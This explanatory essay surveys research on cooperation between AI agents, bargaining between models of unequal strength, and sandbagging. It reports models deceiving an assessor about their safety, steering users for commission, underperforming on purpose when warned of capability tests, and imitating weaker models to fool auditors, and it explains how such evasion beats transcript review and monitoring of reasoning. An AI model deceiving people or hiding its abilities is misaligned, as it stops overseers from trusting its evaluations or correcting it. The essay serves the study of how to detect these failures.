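A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics and planning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning also makes a model less cooperative. Their main test was a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps its points or puts them in a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back but gives 50 to each of the others.

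The first experiment used a single model, GPT-4o, and varied how much it reasoned. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it worked through five or six steps first, the rate dropped by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. Reconsidering its first answer had a similar effect. Because the model stayed the same, differences between models can't explain the drop. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring its own self-interest, so the way it divided up the problem may have made it more likely to keep the points.

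Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from four companies. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials.

| Ordinary model / reasoning version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

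The reasoning version cooperated less than the ordinary one in every pair, but the gap varied greatly. DeepSeek's ordinary model already defected most of the time, and Claude's two versions cooperated at nearly the same rate.

GPT-4o, the less capable model, is the better partner in the first row. In the example with 100 points, a partner that contributes 96 per cent of the time gives each of the others an average of 48 points, compared with 10 from one that contributes 20 per cent of the time. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

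*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group, so in a group of seven an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it gave.

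Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the 2006 experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. It gave five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, and no ordinary model ever gave that few.

One set of results goes the other way. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting was run only once, so the increase may be chance. The increase also did the agents little good, since they earned 37 tokens a round and would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

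Nearly all the models in these two studies date from 2024, so the results are dated. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In four social dilemmas played once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether they reasoned or not. Only GPT-4o, included for comparison, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

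Cooperating did not help GPT-4o, which averaged −0.13 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.14. In a simulated population where higher-earning models spread, cooperative agents such as GPT-4o died out.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the change since 2025. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, which in a game played once means defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of their prompts. The newer result therefore shows that current models follow a selfish instruction competently, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without one.

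None of these experiments let agents choose partners by capability, so they don't show that an agent would prefer a weaker partner. They show only why it might, at least among the 2024 models.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes the reason a selfish agent has to defect in a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Perfect play completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

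The researchers then separated unwillingness from incompetence. In one version, the program made all the requests, so a low score meant that agents were not sending what others asked for. In another, the program answered all the requests, so a low score meant that agents were bad at asking for pieces or submitting tasks. The scores are percentages of perfect play:

| Model | Ordinary game | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
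|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The more capable o3 did far worse than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a capable model, did best. Across the eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models even a correlation of 0.6 would not have been statistically significant.

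Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information, since both did well when the program answered for them. But o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It may have handled a few requests well but mishandled the much larger number that the program produced. A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that seemed unwilling, while step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that lacked competence.

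GPT-4.1-mini was too weak to plot much, but it was also of little use to other agents. Weak partners are also a problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what their partners know. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most language-model agents score very few points in it, while programs trained specifically for the game get nearly perfect scores.

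### Can a shorter memory help?

There is better evidence that limiting an agent's memory can help. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven openly available models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

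In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as memory grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two past rounds in memory, and 21 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more throughout.

In the theory of bounded players, a short memory helps because it stops a player from counting down to the last round, but here there was no known last round. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both visible to the agents for many rounds afterwards. To check this, they replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the record mattered more than its length.

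Most models still needed some memory to cooperate. Without any, they defected because they couldn't tell how the other side had behaved. A long memory also doesn't have to make capable agents less cooperative. After Mistral-7B was trained on examples of reasoning about the future, its cooperation rate with an 80-round memory rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. A designer could therefore either shorten an agent's memory or improve its reasoning, and improving its reasoning would let it keep the longer record for other uses.

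### What a weaker agent loses in bargaining

A capable agent can also take more from a partner without breaking any agreement, by bargaining better. *Project Deal* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, tested this in a market where agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees on their behalf. Each employee received $100. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest.

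For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so using the weaker agent cost its owner about an eighth of that. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The owners didn't notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

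A weak bargainer accepts worse terms, which is bad for its owner but attractive to the other side. Haiku made about two fewer deals per person than Opus, whereas it should have made more if agents had sought out easy counterparts. This is only indirect evidence, because Haiku may have been worse at closing deals, and the agents may not have known which model they were facing.

Other experiments found that weaker agents do worse. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers supply contracts, more capable models realised more of the possible gains and less often agreed to terms that were worse for them than no deal. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns of "significant financial loss" for consumers whose agents are weaker than the seller's.

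Agents may also ignore weakness. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers strong or weak positions by changing their alternatives and how much time they had. The models bargained in much the same way in either position, and weak sellers got almost the same price as strong ones. The experiment varied bargaining position rather than skill, but an agent that ignores a weak position might well ignore limited capability too.

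### Disarming for points

A variant of the board game Diplomacy tests whether agents gain by giving up weapons. In the standard game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to capture 18 supply centres wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules to reward disarmament. Each winter, a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units, so a player with six centres earns nothing if it has six units and four points if it has two. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

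On a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that everyone can disband in the first winter without giving anyone a reason to attack. If one player rebuilds its forces, the others rebuild theirs and take its centres. This threat needs time to work, so if everyone disbands two years before the end, an attacker can seize undefended centres before the others can retaliate. Disarming early is better for all the players, but it requires them to notice an attack and organise a response.

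The models in the experiment were poor at this. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed when playing against copies of themselves, and earned more than players who moved at random. Several other models did no better than random. In other games, an exploiter joined a group of GPT-4 agents. It played peacefully until the others had few units, then switched to a program trained for conquest. Near the end, it disbanded its own forces to collect points.

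A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The GPT-4 agents kept disbanding while a neighbour was plainly hostile and describing its attacks as peaceful. When there were two exploiters, each gained less because they had to share what they captured. Each set of exploiters played only one game, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These models are also now far out of date.

The game also can't show whether disarming wins trust, because the rules award points to a player that disbands, whatever its neighbours think. Measuring trust would require comparing how neighbours treat an armed player and a disarmed one in the same position.

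### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues gave more recent models other ways to restrict themselves. Besides the plain games, they tested arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

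A mediator instead makes the choice for any player that delegates it. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gives up its ability to betray the other only if the other does the same. This removes the risk of going first that players faced in Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games.

The agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. The researchers also tried letting the same pair play repeatedly, and letting agents see new partners' past behaviour. The payoffs below use the same scale as before.

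| Arrangement | Average payoff | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with a longer chain of past behaviour | 0.23 | not calculated |
| New partners, with recent behaviour only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Current models can gain a lot from binding themselves, even when told to be selfish. But an agent needs some competence to make itself trustworthy this way, and the weakest agents gained the least. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with a mediator and 0.45 with a contract, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.87 and 1.06. (Payments under a contract can take an agent above 1.) GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

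### Do agents believe claims of weakness?

An agent's statement that it can't cheat is cheap talk, but other agents might believe it anyway. The closest experiments with language models test other kinds of claims. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had one model assess whether another was safe to deploy. Pham told the second model in its prompt that it was unsafe, and let it confess or deceive.

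All four models tested chose to deceive every time, even without being told to. Every unsafe agent claimed to be safe, so the claim carried no information, yet three of the four models convinced the assessor every time.

In a second game, an adviser could earn a commission by steering a tourist to the wrong restaurant. How often the models tried this without instructions to deceive depended on the set-up. When the tourist fully trusted the adviser and both could see their past consultations, three of the four models tried in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in 85 per cent. When the tourist trusted the adviser less, the models other than Claude rarely tried. According to Pham, the models' attempts succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

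These results probably overstate how gullible current agents are. The listeners were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, and in some conditions the tourist was instructed to trust the adviser fully. The claims were also about motives or restaurants, not about capability, and an agent might be more or less sceptical when another agent claims to be incapable.

Agents can also be too suspicious. When Tewolde and colleagues showed agents the records of new partners, the agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record. A weak agent would gain little by behaving well with partners like these.

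An experiment to settle the matter could use the trust game between Row and Column, with language models in both roles. The researchers would give a random one in ten Rows no command for exploiting Column, and tell Column so. If Column engages with a Row picked at random, it loses 0.6 on average. Different Columns would then learn different things about Row:

| What Column learns | Should Column engage? |
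|---|---|
| Nothing more | No |
| Row says that it can't exploit | No, if capable Rows say so too |
| A reliable record shows that Row lacks the command | Yes |
| Row permanently deletes the command while Column watches | Yes |
| Row runs on a small, old model | No, because using the command takes no skill |

If Columns engaged more often after a bare claim, they would be rewarding a claim that any Row could make. If they engaged more often with Rows labelled as small, old models, they would be trusting general weakness even where it offers no protection. The researchers should assign that label at random, since a small model might otherwise earn trust through its writing style. They should also repeat the game with the same Columns to see whether Columns that had been cheated learned to ignore claims but still used the record.

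Distinguishing a 60 per cent engagement rate from a 50 per cent rate takes about 390 games in each condition, which is easy to run with language models. But 390 games with one model show only how that model behaves, so the number of different models and prompts matters more than the number of games.

### When thinking becomes cheap

AI also affects signals between people. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses the term "mental proof" for an observable act that gives evidence of something in a person's mind, such as an ability or an intention. Many such acts work because thinking takes effort. A detailed apology to a friend shows that the writer has thought about what went wrong and values the friendship enough to make that effort.

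Suppose being forgiven is worth 10 units of effort to someone who values the friendship and 4 to someone who only wants another favour. If a good apology takes 6 units to write, only the first person writes one, so the apology is credible evidence that its writer values the friendship. If using an AI model reduces the effort to 0.1 units, both people send one and the apology no longer distinguishes them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, published in 2023, in which people judged an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar had neither effect.

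A signal can still work if AI reduces the effort it takes without making that effort equal for everyone. Suppose an act takes 3 units of effort for an able person and 8 for a less able one, and brings both the same reward. It separates them when the reward is worth between 3 and 8 units. If AI halves the effort for both, the act separates them only when the reward is worth between 1.5 and 4, so it no longer works for rewards above 4. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this to hurt strangers without a reputation or reliable courts most, because they depend most on such signals.

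These signals show that a person has some ability or attitude, but can't show that a person lacks one. AI reduces the effort that thinking takes, which also changes what we can infer from poor work. A clumsy job application letter once suggested that the applicant couldn't write a better one. Now it may only mean that the applicant didn't use AI, or asked it for a clumsy letter.

Cooperating without calculating loses value as a signal if others can no longer tell when an agent has calculated. In Li and Shirado's experiments, o1 took 26 seconds to answer on average and GPT-4o took less than 2, so a partner could have told them apart by response time. A faster reasoning model would answer too quickly to raise suspicion, and a slow answer may only mean that the server was busy.

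An AI system that admits its limits to a user usually makes itself look worse, so there is less reason to suspect a ploy than when an agent claims to be harmless. But the admission can still be useless. If an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and attaches a warning to every answer, the user learns nothing about which ones to check. If it attaches warnings to only 20 answers, including 15 of its 20 mistakes, 94 per cent of the remaining answers are correct. The user can test the warnings by checking some of the answers, whereas an agent's claim to be incapable of theft is hard to check before a theft occurs.

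## What does a show of weakness reveal about real competence?

Suppose Column wants to know whether Row can pick locks. Column thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it can, and gives Row a lock to open. An agent without the skill fails this test 95 per cent of the time and otherwise succeeds by luck. An agent with the skill fails only 10 per cent of the time if it tries. If Row fails and Column is sure that it tried, Bayes' rule gives

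P(capable, given failure) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

Now suppose a capable Row wants to look unskilled and so fails 90 per cent of the time. The same failure then leaves the probability that Row is capable at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 per cent, so Column has learned almost nothing. How much Column can infer from the failure depends on whether a capable Row would have wanted to fail.

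Column will often be unsure how likely a capable Row is to pretend to fail. The table shows the probability that Row is capable, given that it failed, for different chances of pretending.

| Chance that a capable Row would pretend | After one failure | After ten failures | After ten failures, if pretenders fail 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 16% | 5.5% | 9% |
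| 25% | 24% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 34% | 23% | 33% |
| 100% | 49% | 37% | 50% |

Repeated failures soon rule out a capable Row that is trying, but they are much less useful for ruling out a pretender. They help in the third column only because a pretender that fails 90 per cent of the time still succeeds slightly more often than an agent without the skill. In the last column, the two fail equally often. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a capable Row would pretend in this way, the probability that Row is capable never falls below 9 per cent, however many locks it fails to open.

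A success is informative whatever Row wants. It raises the probability that Row is capable from 50 to 95 per cent if capable agents try, and to 67 per cent even if they all pretend to be incapable. Column should consider Row's motives before interpreting a failure, because a capable agent may fail on purpose. Failing to open a lock is strong evidence of inability in a job applicant at a locksmith's, but not in a burglary suspect.

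### What each kind of limit reveals

An observer who sees a real limit learns about only one ability. If Row has no key, Column can't infer that Row is unable to pick the lock. Even general weakness is an unreliable guide to particular abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found an example while studying sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model won or drew 97 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, while some much larger models did worse.

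A self-imposed limit reveals a choice. When Row deposits its only key with a bank, Column learns that Row understood what Column was afraid of and valued Column's trust more than free access to the strongroom. Column should therefore consider Row more competent than before, even though Row is now less dangerous. Someone else may also make the choice, as when a company restricts what its AI model will do for customers.

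An agent that convincingly feigns a limit shows some skill at pretence, because it has to fail the way an incapable agent would. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how psychologists catch people who don't manage this. Someone who claims to have lost their memory might see 50 pictures and then have to pick each one out from a pair. A person who remembers nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, and has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

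The method did not transfer well to small language models. When researchers told such models to underperform, they tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows this up by shuffling the options. A model that keeps choosing the same position after a shuffle isn't responding to the content of the answers. But a model that doesn't know the answers might do this too, so an evaluator would need to compare its answers with those it gives when it has no reason to fail. The paper also warns that a sophisticated model might imitate a weaker one's pattern of answers as well as its score.

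### Arguing that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous

Developers of AI models have to interpret failures when they decide whether a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- inability: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
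- control: it couldn't do so given the safeguards around it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves well
- deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction on the system. Developers can't safely test whether a model can carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks, harmless tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which a developer wants to show that its model couldn't help a person without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer sets separate hacking exercises for finding flaws and for exploiting them. If people or software using the model can't reach the level of a trainee security specialist, the developer concludes that the model adds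 no unacceptable risk of this kind.

This conclusion depends on several other claims. The developer must have thought of the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, and the exercises must be good substitutes for them. The model must also stay incapable after release, even if people modify it or connect it to better tools. Clymer and colleagues list six such claims in all. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74 per cent. If any were false, the developer would lose its reason for ruling out a catastrophe, though one wouldn't necessarily follow.

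The most important claim here is that the test brought out the model's best performance. Trying to do this is called elicitation, and Goemans and colleagues describe two ways it can fall short. The evaluators may not try hard enough, for instance by giving poor instructions or withholding useful tools, or the model may be sandbagging. In 2024, they thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. A year later, Taylor and colleagues judged that leading models had many of the necessary abilities, such as recognising a test and imitating a weaker model.

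Developers can also have a reason to want a low score. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly if a dangerous ability would delay a profitable release. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) compare deliberate concealment by a developer to Volkswagen's hiding of its cars' emissions from regulators. A regulator who receives a reassuring test result therefore has to consider both the model's motives and the company's.

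Clymer and colleagues recommend looking for a margin of safety. If a model fails even an easy version of a task, a slightly better prompt probably won't enable it to do the hard one. This margin helps if evaluators have missed a useful technique, but it is less reassuring about sandbagging, because a model hiding an ability can fail easy tasks too.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will eventually have to rely on other arguments. This has partly happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic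 relies on safeguards for that risk. For the harder task of developing new weapons, it still relies on inability, arguing with some uncertainty that the models can't replace the rare experts needed.

### Recovering hidden abilities

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

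Exhibiting a capability is different from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical questions. It possesses the capability if it would give good answers under some reasonable prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a model possesses the ability to translate French words if it can do so when told to act as a professional translator, but not if it needs a French–English dictionary in the prompt. A model may therefore possess an ability that nobody has found the right prompt to bring out.

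The most effective method was fine-tuning, a short period of further training, on correct examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject often recovered hidden abilities in others.

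The quality of the examples mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often remained well below its own real ability. This is a problem if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers and so needs only someone who can recognise them. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak one that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

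These were fairly small models, and a naturally hidden ability may be harder to recover than one that researchers have just trained a model to hide. In a separate experiment with very small models, unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as many examples if the model had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later.

Fine-tuning helps because it doesn't rely on the model's willingness to do well. However, it may teach a model something new. Suppose that after fine-tuning, capable models fail only 10 per cent of the time, whether or not they were pretending before. Suppose also that some incapable models learn the task, so that incapable models now fail 70 per cent of the time instead of 95. With even odds beforehand, the results mean:

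| Result after fine-tuning | Chance that the model was already capable |
|---|---|
| It fails | 12.5% |
| It passes | 75% |
| It passes, if fine-tuning teaches incapable models nothing | 95% |

A failure after fine-tuning is good evidence of inability, but a pass doesn't prove that the model was hiding the ability. For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether it was. If the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to modify, an ability that appears after one training example is dangerous whether the example revealed it or taught it.

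### Can auditors identify a sandbagging model?

Taylor and colleagues tested this with a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were honest. The other team, the auditors, had to tell them apart. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

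| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate of the chance it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

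The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had declared all five honest, they would have got three right. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

Cedar fooled the auditors because it had learned to imitate a real weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. This resembles the case in the last column of this section's first table, where pretenders fail just as incapable agents do. The auditors detected Cedar in the second phase because a single correct example greatly improved its performance. They ran out of time to try the same test on the hacking tasks, where later analysis suggests it would have exposed Oak too.

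Yew shows the opposite error, in which an honest agent loses trust because it is weaker than it looks. Yew was a weak model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The auditors found its performance suspicious and were 95 per cent sure that it was sandbagging.

In the later analysis, fine-tuning on one correct example of the task recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, while fine-tuning on other tasks was ineffective. But some honest models also improved after seeing an example, which made them look like sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove any sandbagging, but not rely on it to detect sandbagging. Removing it is enough for an inability argument, which depends only on the model's true ability. To judge whether the model is trustworthy, a developer would still need to know whether it had been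 sandbagging.

The rules of the game barred the first team from submitting an honest model whose performance on any of the tasks had dropped by more than five percentage points during preparation, because there was no reliable way to tell whether such a model had lost the ability or learned to hide it. Even the people who trained the models, with complete access to them, couldn't prove that an ability was gone.

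The game involved one team of auditors and only ten models, including those from a practice round, so it can't show how often auditors would succeed in general. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model and had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that reasons about whether to underperform might give itself away, or might resist fine-tuning in ways these models couldn't.

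### Evidence from 2026

An ordinary model's confession to sandbagging is not good evidence that it is sandbagging, which limits the usefulness of the simplest check, asking the model. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly incriminated itself on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. The larger model falsely confessed, for example, that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model.

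Evaluators can also vary the model's incentive. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests models on data-analysis tasks with and without a warning that the task is part of a test of dangerous capabilities and that doing well will lead to the removal of some of the model's abilities. A model that does much worse with the warning is probably underperforming on purpose, and evaluators can see this without knowing its true ability in advance. The models had instructions to hide their abilities, so the experiment tests a way to detect hiding and doesn't show that models would do it unprompted. The method would also miss a model that suspected a test in both conditions and failed in both.

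The type of task may also matter. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to make models more aware of being tested could lead them to underperform. But on coding tasks, models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would underperform and then wrote correct code. The paper suggests that tests with structured, checkable outputs may be more reliable than multiple-choice questions, and that reading a model's reasoning could help catch sandbagging.

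Reading a model's reasoning will help less if models learn to control what they write there. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best at this of the models it has tested, and treats the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 on tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model rated 500 transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from hacking tests, and none scored more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. For the chemical and biological tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would look like an inability in the results.

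If the rating model would have noticed every case, finding none in 500 transcripts implies with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.6 per cent, or about 1 per cent for the 300 hacking transcripts. But Anthropic calls this a lightweight check, and it relies on reading transcripts, one of the methods that failed to expose Cedar. The check is good evidence against clumsy or openly discussed sandbagging, but much weaker evidence against careful imitation of a less capable model.

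### Low scores that nobody intended

A model can also score far below its ability without anyone intending it to. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work them out by experimenting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent under one test set-up and 99.9 per cent under another.

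The set-ups differed mainly in what the model could retain. In the standard one, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it could also keep its earlier reasoning, which the organisers couldn't read, and its software condensed long histories. OpenAI had designed the model to use these features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
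| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the set-up made more difference than any change in reasoning effort. It didn't require more spending, since the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000. An evaluator who kept the standard set-up and only increased the effort and budget would still have badly underestimated what the model could do.

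The same thing had happened with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was surprised by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working out each game afresh. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the organisers' results for Astra show a similar effect.

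ARC Prize says that the standard set-up compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The second result is the relevant one for an inability argument, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would choose whatever set-up worked best. Suppose a developer considered a model safe if it scored below 70 per cent on some test of dangerous abilities. A gap like Astra's would put the model below that limit in one set-up and far above it in the other.

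Comparing scores from different set-ups also leads to mistakes about progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the second figure came from the standard set-up. In that set-up, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement but well short of a perfect score.

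### One model with two sets of limits

The limits a user meets may come from safeguards rather than from the model itself. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Fable is available to the public and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

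An outside tester could easily underestimate Fable's hacking skills. When a safeguard detects a risky request, it can end the conversation or pass it to a less capable model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took over after blocked cybersecurity requests, so a tester would then measure the safeguard's sensitivity and Opus 4.8's ability. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most users would therefore rarely have triggered them, but someone asking mainly about hacking would have done so often.

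Anthropic imposed this limit and can relax it for chosen customers. It isn't feigned weakness, because Anthropic says openly that the two are the same model. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the limit supports a control argument but not an inability argument, and it protects the public only as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos to find out what the underlying model can do, and Fable to find out what the public will experience.

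Anthropic found that passing conversations to weaker models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because those models were less aligned with what Anthropic wants. They were also less able to give dangerous help. A user whose request triggers the safeguard may therefore get a model that is somewhat more willing to do harm but less capable of it.
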